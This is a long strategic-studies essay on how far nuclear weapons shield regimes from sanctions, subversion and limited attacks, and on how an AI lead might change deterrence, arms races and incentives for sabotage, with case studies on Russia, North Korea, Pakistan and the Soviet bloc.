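Leaders also differ in how much risk they will take, and some accept poor odds when waiting looks worse. In 1941, many of Japan's leaders doubted they could win a long war against the United States, but they attacked because an American oil embargo was steadily weakening their forces. Democracies have considered starting wars for similar reasons. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department, argues that people tend to forget this because they don't want to think of democracies as planning to attack first.

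## Do nuclear weapons protect a regime from sanctions, subversion and limited attack?

A state that decides against a disarming strike can still try to weaken a nuclear-armed rival slowly. It can cut off the rival's trade, help its domestic opponents, sabotage its industry or arm a neighbor that is fighting it. An AI lead could strengthen all of these methods, but states used them long before AI, and that history gives some idea of how much of this pressure nuclear weapons prevent.

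### Why nuclear threats fit slow harm badly

A nuclear threat is easiest to believe when it is a response to one visible and intolerable act, such as an invasion. Sanctions do their harm over years, so there is never a day when launching is clearly better than waiting. Sanctions that cut a regime's income by 3 percent a year would reduce it by about a quarter in a decade, but in each of those years a nuclear war would do the regime far more harm. A nuclear strike also wouldn't restore the regime's access to banks or find buyers for its coal. When an attacker can deny responsibility, as with an unexplained factory fire, the regime may not know whom to threaten.

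Strategists noticed this problem early in the Cold War. In 1954, the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart reasoned that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely (quoted in Krepon, *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*). The Eisenhower administration threatened massive nuclear retaliation partly to discourage local aggression. Few people believed the threat, because the Soviet Union could retaliate massively too.

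Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, developed this observation into what theorists now call the *stability–instability paradox*. The more certain two states are that neither can win a nuclear war, the less they fear that a smaller conflict will become one, and the freer they feel to fight below the nuclear level. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025), in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, apply the idea to East Asia, where they consider a limited war at sea more likely than a land war was in Cold War Europe.

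The paradox does not explain every small war between nuclear powers. S. Paul Kapur argued in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) that it fits South Asia poorly. If both countries were sure that a conventional war would stay conventional, India's stronger army could punish Pakistan for attacks by militants. On Kapur's account, Pakistan has been able to take risks because India fears that a conventional war might turn nuclear. Statistical evidence does not clearly support the paradox either. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were neither significantly less likely than other pairs to fight wars nor significantly more likely to fight at low levels.

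A conflict could turn nuclear by accident even when neither side would choose nuclear war. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) models this risk as accumulating as the fighting continues. In this model, the chance that a conflict turns nuclear is *n* / (*n* + *α*/(*p*(1 − *p*))), where *p* is one side's chance of winning, *n* is the rate of nuclear accidents and *α* measures how fast wars end. With *n* at 0.04 and *α* at 1, that chance is about 1 percent when the sides are evenly matched and 0.4 percent when one side is 90 percent likely to win, because one-sided wars end sooner.

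An AI lead that made conflicts more one-sided could therefore reduce the danger of accidents. But the model covers only disputes that neither side considers worth a deliberate nuclear war, and a sudden, crushing conventional defeat could make the loser fear for its survival.

The paradox also depends on both sides having a secure second-strike capability. A weaker state that thought its rival was close to being able to disarm it might mistake a cyberattack or a border clash for the start of a disarming strike. A leading state that pursues a disarming capability therefore makes its own gradual pressure more dangerous.

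### What the doctrines say and what has happened

President Putin approved Russia's current policy, the Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, on 19 November 2024. It gives five conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. On a literal reading, Ukraine has met or come close to meeting four of them.

| Condition in the 2024 text | Closest event in the war with Ukraine |
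|---|---|
| Reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies | Ukraine fired American ATACMS ballistic missiles at the Bryansk region on the day Putin approved the text |
| Use of weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies or its forces abroad | None |
| Actions against critical infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response | Ukrainian drones flew at early-warning radars in May 2024 and at strategic bombers in June 2025 |
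| Conventional aggression that critically threatens sovereignty or territorial integrity | Ukrainian troops occupied part of the Kursk region from August 2024 |
| Reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the border | Ukraine sent more than 300 drones in one night in March 2025, by Russia's count |

The 2024 text allows nuclear use in these cases but does not promise it, so Russia did not break a promise by holding back. The text also lists uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use as a principle of deterrence. Two of the events came earlier, when the 2020 version applied. Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* explains that the 2020 version required a conventional attack to threaten "the very existence of the state", which the incursion into Kursk clearly did not do. The 2020 version already included the clause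 on disrupting a nuclear response.

None of the five conditions mentions sanctions, propaganda or support for dissidents. A separate list of "risks" that nuclear deterrence should neutralize includes a rival's missile defenses, anti-satellite weapons, space-based strike systems and combat drones. A state with a large AI lead would probably build most of these. Russia has therefore warned more explicitly about weapons that could disarm it than about economic pressure.

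North Korea's law of September 2022 is broader. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* summarizes its five conditions:

- a nuclear or other mass-destruction attack, under way or imminent
- any strike on the leadership or nuclear command, under way or imminent
- a lethal attack on important strategic targets, under way or imminent
- an operational need to stop a war from expanding or to seize the initiative in one
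- a catastrophic crisis for the existence of the state and the safety of the people.

Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, points out that the law's wording is vague enough to permit a first strike, even against a state without nuclear weapons. The last condition could arguably cover an uprising that the regime blamed on foreigners.

In practice, North Korea has responded to outside information with threats much smaller than nuclear ones. In August 2015, the two Koreas exchanged artillery fire after South Korea resumed loudspeaker propaganda broadcasts at the border. The North threatened further attacks, and the crisis ended with a deal under which the South switched off the loudspeakers. The North got what it wanted with conventional weapons, in a dispute where a nuclear threat would have been hard to believe.

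### Limited attacks on Russia

Ukraine's move into Kursk in August 2024 was the first foreign occupation of Russian land since the Second World War. Maeda's *Modern Warfare and the Nuclear Shadow* attributes Russia's muted nuclear response to the incursion's limited scale, since Ukraine could not threaten Russia's heartland and said it wanted a buffer zone. Russia brought in North Korean troops and had retaken most of the area with conventional forces by spring 2025.

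The attack on Russia's bombers came closer to its nuclear deterrent. On 1 June 2025, Ukrainian operators launched small drones from trucks hidden near several air bases and controlled them through Russia's mobile phone network. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* cites Ukrainian sources as saying the drones hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least 13. *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* reports that independent analysts have confirmed hits on 22. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted at least seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers among the losses.

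Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats the attack as a failure of Russia's nuclear threats, because Moscow had long insisted that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. But the damage to those forces was small. Russia's 60 to 70 strategic bombers make up about a tenth of its deployed strategic nuclear missiles and bombers, so losing seven to 13 of them would reduce the total by only 1 or 2 percent and would not affect its silos or submarines. The Carnegie Endowment concluded that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response when they are part of a local conventional war.

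The attacks on early-warning radars a year earlier were arguably more dangerous, because Russia relies on warning from those radars to launch its missiles before they are destroyed. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, said in Meduza's *Untangling Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that the United States had probably hinted to Ukraine to be careful with certain targets. If he is right, Russia's arsenal made the United States, Ukraine's main supplier, more cautious than Ukraine itself.

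That difference makes sense, because Russia had already invaded Ukraine and was bombing its cities, so it had fewer further punishments to threaten, whereas the United States was not at war and had a great deal to lose. Within weeks of the 2022 invasion, President Biden ruled out direct intervention, saying it would mean "World War III", and rejected a no-fly zone. Maeda adds that Washington supplied heavier weapons only gradually and at first forbade Ukraine to fire American rockets into Russia. He concludes that Russian threats failed to stop the arms supplies but probably helped keep NATO forces out. He is cautious about the second conclusion because Western governments may not have cared enough about Ukraine to fight for it anyway, and their internal records remain secret.

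### India's strikes on Pakistan

Pakistan faced a direct attack from another nuclear power. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and the next day suspended the treaty governing their shared rivers. Pakistan replied that diverting the water would be an act of war. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism, including four in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. Three nights later India hit at least 11 military sites.

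*Four Days in May* (2025), an early assessment by the political scientist Christopher Clary for the Stimson Center, describes India's strikes on Pakistan as only the second time that one nuclear power had used air power on another's territory. India's targets included Nur Khan air base, which is close to the capital and a little over a kilometer from the offices that manage Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Clary found no good evidence for rumors that India had also struck a nuclear storage site.

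Both governments tried to control the escalation. India did not attack Pakistan's military on the first night and described its strikes as non-escalatory, and Clary notes that there was less open nuclear signaling than in many earlier crises. But the United States, which had planned to stay out, intervened on 9 May after receiving alarming intelligence. Nobody has said publicly what the intelligence was. Clary suggests Washington may have seen preparations to fire missiles or changes in Pakistan's nuclear readiness. A ceasefire followed on 10 May.

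*Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), from BASIC, a British research group that works on nuclear risk, attributes the restraint to "mutual confidence", meaning that each side trusts the other not to force it to choose between a humiliating defeat and nuclear war. Pakistan's nuclear weapons therefore seem to have limited India's aims much more than its willingness to attack.

### Sanctions and the partners who weaken them

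Nuclear weapons have done even less to prevent economic pressure. The UN Security Council banned most of North Korea's main exports in 2016 and 2017, after it tested several nuclear bombs. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North's exports fell by 86 percent in 2018 and that its economy shrank by about 4 percent. Yet the arsenal kept growing, and Kim Jong Un said his country would keep its weapons even under 100 years of sanctions, according to DW. Shin's *With New Law on Nuclear Forces Policy* recounts that he also accused Washington of using sanctions to turn his people against the ruling party.

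Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022 and barred it from buying advanced electronics. Russia's economy shrank by 1 to 2 percent that year, grew by about 4 percent in each of the next two years on heavy military spending, then slowed sharply in 2025. The sanctions could have been tougher, but Western governments' own economic interests limited them more visibly than Russia's nuclear weapons did. The G7 countries capped the price of Russian oil instead of trying to keep it off the market, largely because they feared a rise in world prices.

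Neither regime's survival shows that nuclear weapons protect a government from sanctions, since Cuba's government has survived an American embargo for more than 60 years without them. Sanctions often fail. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), a large study by Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, judged about a third of sanctions episodes at least partly successful, while Robert Pape's *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) argued that the share was under 5 percent.

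Trading partners explain much more than nuclear weapons do about how Russia and North Korea have withstood sanctions. China accounts for more than 90 percent of North Korea's recorded trade. Russia's trade with China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024, and its share of India's oil imports rose from almost nothing to over a third. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then receiving shells from North Korea, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Nuclear weapons could not have replaced the buyers of Russian oil or the fuel that North Korea gets from China.

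A patron therefore has more economic power over a small nuclear state than a distant rival does. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, cites China's control of coal and food imports as an example of outside leverage over Pyongyang. China has been reluctant to use this leverage, partly because it does not want a collapse on its border. An American AI lead would not change that preference, but a Chinese lead would add to China's existing leverage.

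A ruthless regime may survive even the loss of its patron. Soviet subsidies to North Korea ended around 1991, and the demographers Daniel Goodkind and Loraine West estimate that the famine that followed killed between 600,000 and a million people. The Kim family kept power throughout, and the famine ended about eight years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

### Subversion in the Soviet bloc

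The United States and its allies waged political warfare against the Soviet bloc for four decades. The most aggressive part of that campaign was the first to fail. From 1949 into the early 1950s, American and British agencies sent armed émigrés into Albania, Ukraine and the Baltic republics, where communist security services caught or killed most of them. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who spied for Moscow, betrayed some of the operations.

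Western broadcasting lasted much longer. Surveys of travelers in *Cold War Broadcasting* (2010), edited by A. Ross Johnson and Eugene Parta, suggest that around a third of Soviet urban adults and close to half of Eastern European adults regularly listened to Western stations. The broadcasts continued as the Soviet arsenal grew to about 40,000 warheads. Communist governments jammed the signals and imprisoned people who spread forbidden material. In 1981, a bombing sponsored by Romania's secret police damaged Radio Free Europe's Munich headquarters.

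It is much harder to show how far this campaign weakened the regimes. The CIA spent less than $20 million between 1983 and 1991 on Solidarity, the Polish opposition movement, according to Seth Jones's *A Covert Action* (2018). The money paid for printing and broadcasting equipment that helped the movement survive underground. But Poles had built Solidarity into a movement of about ten million members before the government banned it.

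Foreign media can also help a regime. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used surveys from the late 1980s to compare East Germans who could receive West German television with those around Dresden who could not. It found that access made people more satisfied with life in East Germany and with its government, apparently because they watched mainly for entertainment.

The Eastern bloc fell when Mikhail Gorbachev refused to use troops to save its governments. Soviet nuclear weapons could not help them against strikers in Gdańsk or crowds in Leipzig.

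### What nuclear weapons seem to limit

In all of these cases, outsiders applied heavy pressure but stopped short of certain steps. The arsenal may explain their restraint, though there are usually other explanations.

| Target | What the arsenal failed to prevent | What outsiders held back from | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bloc | Broadcasts, covert funding | Military help for Hungary's uprising in 1956 | The size of the Soviet army |
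| North Korea | Sanctions, loudspeaker broadcasts | Bombing its weapons | Artillery within range of Seoul |
| Russia | Sanctions, arms for Ukraine, attacks on its territory | Sending NATO forces to fight | Limited Western interest in Ukraine |
| Pakistan | Air and missile strikes near its capital | Invasion, known attacks on nuclear sites | Aircraft losses, American pressure |

The contrast with Iran and Venezuela strengthens the case that North Korea's nuclear weapons mattered. Like North Korea, both countries had been under heavy American sanctions for years. In 2026 the United States helped to kill Iran's leader and captured Venezuela's, and neither country could retaliate with a nuclear weapon. Nuclear weapons seem to limit how directly outsiders attack a regime, but to give it little protection against poverty, isolation or unpopularity.

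### What an AI lead could add to economic pressure

AI could make sanctions harder to evade by comparing ship movements, satellite images, customs records and company registries to find hidden owners and falsely declared cargoes. If inspectors then seize a share *q* of smuggled goods, a smuggler has to charge 1/(1 − *q*) times the usual price to break even. Seizing 10 percent raises the price by 11 percent, seizing half doubles it, and seizing 90 percent multiplies it by ten. A regime might still pay ten times the usual price for missile guidance chips, but it could not run a modern economy at such prices.

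But governments also have to act on the violations they detect. For years, the UN panel documented North Korean smuggling with photographs and ship names, and many governments did little about it. Using AI to detect more violations would not stop a truck that China allows across its border.

Advanced chips are easier to withhold from a country than oil or coal because so few companies can make them. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, though it has since changed the rules several times. The restrictions have not left China far behind. Pimpale put the American lead at about seven months in 2026. The restrictions could matter more if AI progress depended more on the number of chips.

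Keeping AI models from a rival is harder than keeping chips from it. If a model is open-weight, meaning its developers have released its parameters, anyone can copy it. If it is closed, spies can still steal the file. Russia and North Korea could use a Chinese model even if they could never train one as good.

The leading state might also outgrow its rival. If its economy grew by 30 percent a year for a decade while the rival's grew by 1 percent, the ratio between them would grow about 12-fold. For the United States and Russia, it would rise from 15, Winter-Levy's figure, to nearly 190. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that growth of this kind would leave Russia with little influence apart from its nuclear weapons and eventually make it vulnerable to political collapse, as the Soviet Union was.

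North Korea is a strong counterexample. The American economy is already about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but the regime has outlasted six American presidencies, from George H. W. Bush's to Joe Biden's, since the Soviet collapse began to impoverish the country.

A poor regime can survive if it controls its borders and keeps its soldiers and police loyal. The Soviet comparison is also uncertain, because the Soviet Union had spent heavily on its military for decades before it collapsed. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), the historian Stephen Kotkin puts more weight on Gorbachev's reforms, which undid the system he was trying to save.

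### Can AI persuade people to turn against a regime?

Recent experiments show that conversations with AI can change political opinions. The largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, involved almost 77,000 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A model tuned to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by about 16 percentage points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. Roughly 40 percent of a conversation's effect remained a month later. The most persuasive models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and they were less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

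*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested whether AI models could persuade voters during election campaigns. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the model's candidate moved about 10 points.

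These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to talk to an AI and risked nothing by changing their minds. A foreign government would first have to reach its audience. If it reached 1 percent of a country's people and moved their opinions by 10 points, and 40 percent of that shift remained, average opinion in the country would shift by 0.04 points.

Most influence campaigns that outsiders have exposed failed at this first step. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, examined five years of covert pro-Western accounts aimed at Russia, China, Iran and other countries. Most posts got only a handful of likes or shares, and only 19 percent of the accounts had over 1,000 followers. In May 2024 OpenAI described five campaigns that had used its models, none of which had reached many real people. The most successful campaigns may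 remain secret, so this record probably understates what such campaigns can achieve.

A small change in opinion can sometimes start a revolt. Timur Kuran explained why in *Now Out of Never* (1991), a study of the revolutions of 1989. Suppose each person in a group of ten will protest once a certain share of the group is already protesting. One needs nobody else, two need 20 percent, and the others need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. One person protests and nobody follows. If one of the two who need 20 percent becomes slightly braver and needs only 10, that person joins, then the next, until nine of the ten are protesting. But people under a dictatorship hide their thresholds, so a foreign government could not easily tell whether its propaganda had brought a country close to revolt.

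AI could help dissidents more directly by translating material, teaching them to avoid surveillance or helping them get around censorship. Such help would probably matter most where an organized opposition already exists, as it did in Poland. But Erica Chenoweth found in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, well below the rate in earlier decades, partly because governments had learned to counter them.

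### Censorship and the regime's own AI

People who can get around censorship may not read what it blocks. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half never used it, and access alone had little effect on what the students knew or believed. When the researchers also encouraged students to read foreign news for a few months, many kept reading it and became more critical of the government. An AI companion might encourage millions of people in the same way, if the regime let them use it.

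North Korea monitors and censors its citizens' phones. A North Korean smartphone that the BBC examined in 2025 secretly took a screenshot every five minutes and replaced the words "South Korea" with "puppet state". The Institute for the Study of War thinks that fear of outside information may be one reason Kim Jong Un has abandoned reunification and cut ties with the South. It also reports that, at the 2026 party congress, he ordered the development of AI for defense.

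AI has already helped China control unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments there bought more facial-recognition AI after protests, and that the purchases made later protests less likely. But Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts describe a weakness of surveillance in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023). People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so an AI trained on what they write may give a false picture of their views.

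A regime doesn't need the world's best AI to block foreign services or to watch and punish its own citizens, and the leading state has to work through whatever gaps remain. Similarly, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a superhuman persuader might manipulate an official who had no AI help, but not one whose own trusted AI checked the arguments.

### Many small demands

A leading state could combine these methods to take what it wants gradually, without ever demanding anything worth a nuclear war. Strategists call this *salami tactics*. In the essay's example, the United States would slowly build overwhelming conventional superiority around Taiwan while using propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war over the island was unwinnable. Automated and deniable attacks on a rival's industry could widen the gap.

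The leading state might not need to make demands. Dan Altman found in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) that states seized territory 112 times between 1918 and 2016, usually in small pieces, whereas public threats won territory only 13 times. But most of the states that lost territory had no nuclear weapons, and Pakistan failed when it tried to seize mountain positions near Kargil from nuclear-armed India in 1999.

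Repeated demands are dangerous because nobody knows how much a regime will tolerate losing before it uses a nuclear weapon. Suppose its limit is equally likely to be any share, from 0 to 100 percent, of what it values. The first demand, for 5 percent, carries a 5 percent risk of nuclear war. After the regime has given up half, a demand for another 5 percent carries a 10 percent risk, and after it has given up 80 percent, a 25 percent risk. The chance of taking half without a nuclear war is 50 percent.

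Real thresholds may move as both sides get used to each step. India massed troops in 2001, raided across the Kashmir dividing line in 2016, bombed undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019 and struck air bases across Pakistan in 2025. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* describes this progression as a growing willingness to act below the nuclear threshold. Western states also sent Ukraine heavier arms step by step. In both cases, the side taking the steps could treat its opponent's earlier restraint as evidence that the next step was safe, but it had no proof that the threshold had moved.

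AI might estimate a leader's threshold for using nuclear weapons from speeches, intercepted messages and past behavior, but it would have almost no cases of nuclear use to learn from. The leader may not know the threshold either. As the essay points out, such a decision can depend on domestic politics or personal honor, so a leader might tolerate great losses and then react violently to a minor insult.

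Small demands are also safest when the target believes they will stop. The mutual confidence between India and Pakistan that BASIC describes depends on each side expecting the other to leave it a tolerable way out. A regime that saw sanctions, sabotage and propaganda as parts of a plan to destroy it would treat each new demand as a step towards that end, and might decide to fight while it was still strong enough.

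## Could a lagging state adapt before the lead became decisive?

A regime that expects to grow weaker can rebuild its deterrent, if it has time, instead of giving in or fighting early.

Suppose the leading state needs *B* years to build weapons that could disarm its rival. The rival notices after *n* years and then needs *r* years to restore its ability to retaliate. The leader could disarm its rival only if *n* + *r* is greater than *B*, and only for *n* + *r* − *B* years. If the weapons take three years to build and the rival notices after one, a response that takes 18 months is ready in time. A response that takes five years, as designing and building a new class of submarine might, leaves the rival vulnerable for three years.

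The leader can start working on a way around a lagging state's countermeasure once it appears. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a deterrent therefore mainly gains a state time, which helps only if the state can use that time to improve its AI and its forces. The essay imagines the United States acquiring a full force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers. In reality, such weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to respond. Fearon is less pessimistic about states without advanced AI because he thinks they have many ways to preserve some ability to retaliate.

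Economists similarly disagree about whether leads last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes one view in which rivals imitate the leader and erode its advantage, and another in which AI lets the leader make its lead permanent.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The race also depends on the cost-exchange ratio. In Pimpale's example, another missile costs the lagging state $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs the leader $10 million. The leader loses this competition because it has to spend ten dollars for each dollar its rival spends. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the leader spends only ten cents per dollar and has strong reason to keep building.

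But a fall from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million and the ratio to one to one. The example's starting ratio of 10 to one is also much more favorable to the leader than the American Physical Society's 1,000 to one for orbital interceptors, which a tenfold cut would reduce to 100 to one.

A rich state can afford to spend far more on missile defense than a poor adversary spends on missiles. If the United States had to spend $100 for every $1 its adversary spent, it could match a North Korean buildup with a tenth of the share of GDP that North Korea devoted to it, because the American economy is about a thousand times as large. Russia's economy is a fifteenth the size of America's, so matching a Russian buildup would take almost seven times Russia's share. China's is nearly two thirds the size, so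 matching a Chinese buildup would take more than 60 times China's share. Cheaper interceptors could therefore defeat a North Korean buildup long before they made much difference to a Chinese one.

### Would hardware really become ten times cheaper?

Pimpale's forecast does not assume better robots, so metal, propellant, machine time and hands-on labor would cost about what they do now. A weapon could become ten times cheaper only if these inputs make up a tenth or less of its current cost, counting the whole supply chain.

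Some of the spending that seems to be for intellectual work also pays for physical tests. Pimpale attributes the high price of star trackers partly to qualification testing, which checks that hardware will survive conditions such as vibration, heat and vacuum. AI can plan the tests and analyze the results, but a technician or a robot still has to run them. He also attributes the price to small production runs, which leave few buyers to share the fixed costs. A large order would lower the price without any AI, and a lagging state that built missiles or decoys in bulk would get the same saving.

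Building new factories and training new crews also takes time. Fearon expects a delay between almost every AI-generated idea and its military use. He suspects that the largest gains will go to whichever state uses AI to make its arms industry much more efficient, and he thinks that doing so depends more on government and organization than on AI.

Orbital weapons would also take time to launch. The physicists think 16,000 interceptors would be needed against ten solid-fuel North Korean missiles, and these would weigh about 9,600 tonnes with their housings. A reusable Falcon 9 carries roughly 17 tonnes to low orbit, so launching them all would take about 560 flights, or more than three years at SpaceX's 2025 pace of about 165 Falcon 9 launches a year. Larger rockets would shorten the work, but a rival could watch every launch and count what went up.

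A tenfold saving therefore seems more plausible for sensors and electronics than for rocket motors or launches. That would help the leader find weapons sooner than it would help shoot them down.

### What the lagging state could do

The times in this table are rough estimates for a state without advanced AI.

| Reply | Time | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More warheads and missiles | Months to several years | About $20 million per missile | Needs plutonium or enriched uranium |
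| Decoys and tunnels | Weeks to a few years | Low | The leader may learn to recognize them |
| Launch on warning | Weeks for new orders, years for satellites and radars | Low to high | A false alarm could start a war |
| Delivery that avoids missile defense | Years | High for new weapons, lower for smuggling | Leaders may lose control of hidden weapons |
| Imported AI | Days to copy a model, years to gather enough chips | Low to high | The supplier can cut it off |
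| A patron's protection | Months | Some independence | The patron may not risk its own cities |
| Arms control | Years | Low | The leader may see no reason to agree |
| Sabotage of the leader's AI | Months or more | Low for cyberattacks | Could start the war it is meant to prevent |

A state can also delegate or automate retaliation, at the price of more accidents.

A state that already has fissile material can build more weapons quickly. China dug about 320 silos in roughly three years in the early 2020s, and North Korea probably has enough fissile material to add 30 warheads to its 60. Pimpale accepts that a buildup would work in the short term, since the leading state would have to enlarge its own forces before it could strike. He expects it to fail later if each new silo costs the lagging state more to build than it costs the leading state to defeat.

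Even good missile defense can't stop a bomb that arrives some other way. Fearon suggests that a frightened state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's country, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or hide them on the seabed or in distant orbits. It could also use a fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down before it completes a circuit, so it can approach from unexpected directions. He also passes on a colleague's idea of moving submarines that can no longer hide at sea to large inland lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia.

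Other ways to deliver nuclear weapons are slow to develop or dangerous. American missile defense helped motivate Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross oceans and destroy coastal targets. But Putin unveiled it only in 2018, 16 years after the United States left the treaty that limited such defenses. Treaties forbid nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed. A smuggled bomb could fall into the wrong hands, and its discovery could start a war. It also deters only a rival that knows or suspects it exists, and such a rival will start searching for it.

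A patron could offer a small state protection faster than the state could build its own. China and Russia have both promised by treaty, in 1961 and 2024 respectively, to help North Korea if it is attacked. The treaties wouldn't assure Kim Jong Un that either country would risk its own cities for him, but an attacker could not rule it out.

Arms control could cap the satellites and interceptors that threaten a deterrent, or the computing power used for weapons research. Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign, because only the laggard would gain, but a leader might accept limits to avoid a much larger rival arsenal or an attack on its data centers. Verification is a harder obstacle. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same RAND volume as Fearon, point out that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would have to examine a state's economic and military secrets. They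 propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" and agree on standards, such as special hardware, for making military systems recognizable. Interceptors and radar satellites are much easier to count than software, so a treaty limiting them might be more realistic.

### Sabotaging the leader's AI

Instead of protecting its weapons, a lagging state could attack the source of the lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that great powers will not sit still while a rival builds an AI that could dominate them. They describe a series of steps a threatened state could take:

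1. spy on the project
2. secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often
3. openly attack its data centers or their power supply by cyber means
4. destroy them with missiles
5. threaten other targets.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff it calls *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, in which a state would have little reason to race ahead because it expects rivals to sabotage its project. The paper argues that the threat is credible because no current defense can protect above-ground data centers from hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. To keep sabotage from turning into a wider war, the paper recommends that states agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centers far from cities and allow inspections. An AI inspector might protect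 secrets by reporting only whether a site complied.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. He puts a 70 percent chance on China expecting an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he puts a 60 percent chance on Chinese sabotage delaying American AI by at least six months. If the sabotage succeeds, he puts a 60 percent chance on the United States backing down. By these estimates, the chance that all three claims hold is about 25 percent.

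Sabotage that delayed American AI by six months would nearly erase a seven-month lead, but only if China kept working on its own AI. Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China did both, so China might have to accept limits on its own AI too. He also suggests that Russia could have more reason than China to use sabotage, because it has no other way to compete in AI.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). He thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that spies would learn enough to justify starting a war, since AI progress has no obvious point at which a project becomes intolerable. He argues that Cold War stability came from each side's inability to strike first and get away with it, whereas MAIM requires both sides to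 be constantly ready to strike first.

Delaney partly addresses the lack of a defined threshold. NATO has never said exactly which Russian drones or aircraft it would shoot down, yet Russia probably intrudes less than it would if it knew it would go unpunished. A state could also start with minor sabotage, letting its rival learn from these responses what it won't tolerate.

Sabotage may also come too late. Pimpale notes that attacks on training runs achieve little once the leader has trained a sufficiently capable AI. Stuxnet is a discouraging precedent because it took years to develop and Iran replaced the damaged machines within months. The threat of sabotage seems more likely to slow a leader than to stop it.

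### Riding out a rival's lead

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive any stage of the AI race, whoever is ahead. The country would make its data centers, networks and supply chains harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The strategy is inspired by the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry and is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

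Mazarr proposes a similar arrangement called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would spread out and protect its own. He also wants the United States to invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. His case depends on his prediction that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment will give one state complete dominance.

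These proposals are safer than sabotage if progress is gradual, because each side has time to notice a threat and respond. If one state made ten years of military progress in a single year, a promise not to attack would reassure nobody, and a plan to counter new weapons might always be out of date. The proposals are also written for a superpower. A poorer state could not protect its whole economy, but it could use the same approach to protect a few dozen launchers, their crews and their radios.

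### How fear of a lead could bring war sooner

The danger begins before anyone can carry out a disarming strike. Pimpale expects states that fear for their deterrents to enlarge their arsenals, rely more on launch on warning, threaten each other's satellites and target each other's chip industries. Each step could make the next crisis more dangerous, even if the weapons they feared never worked.

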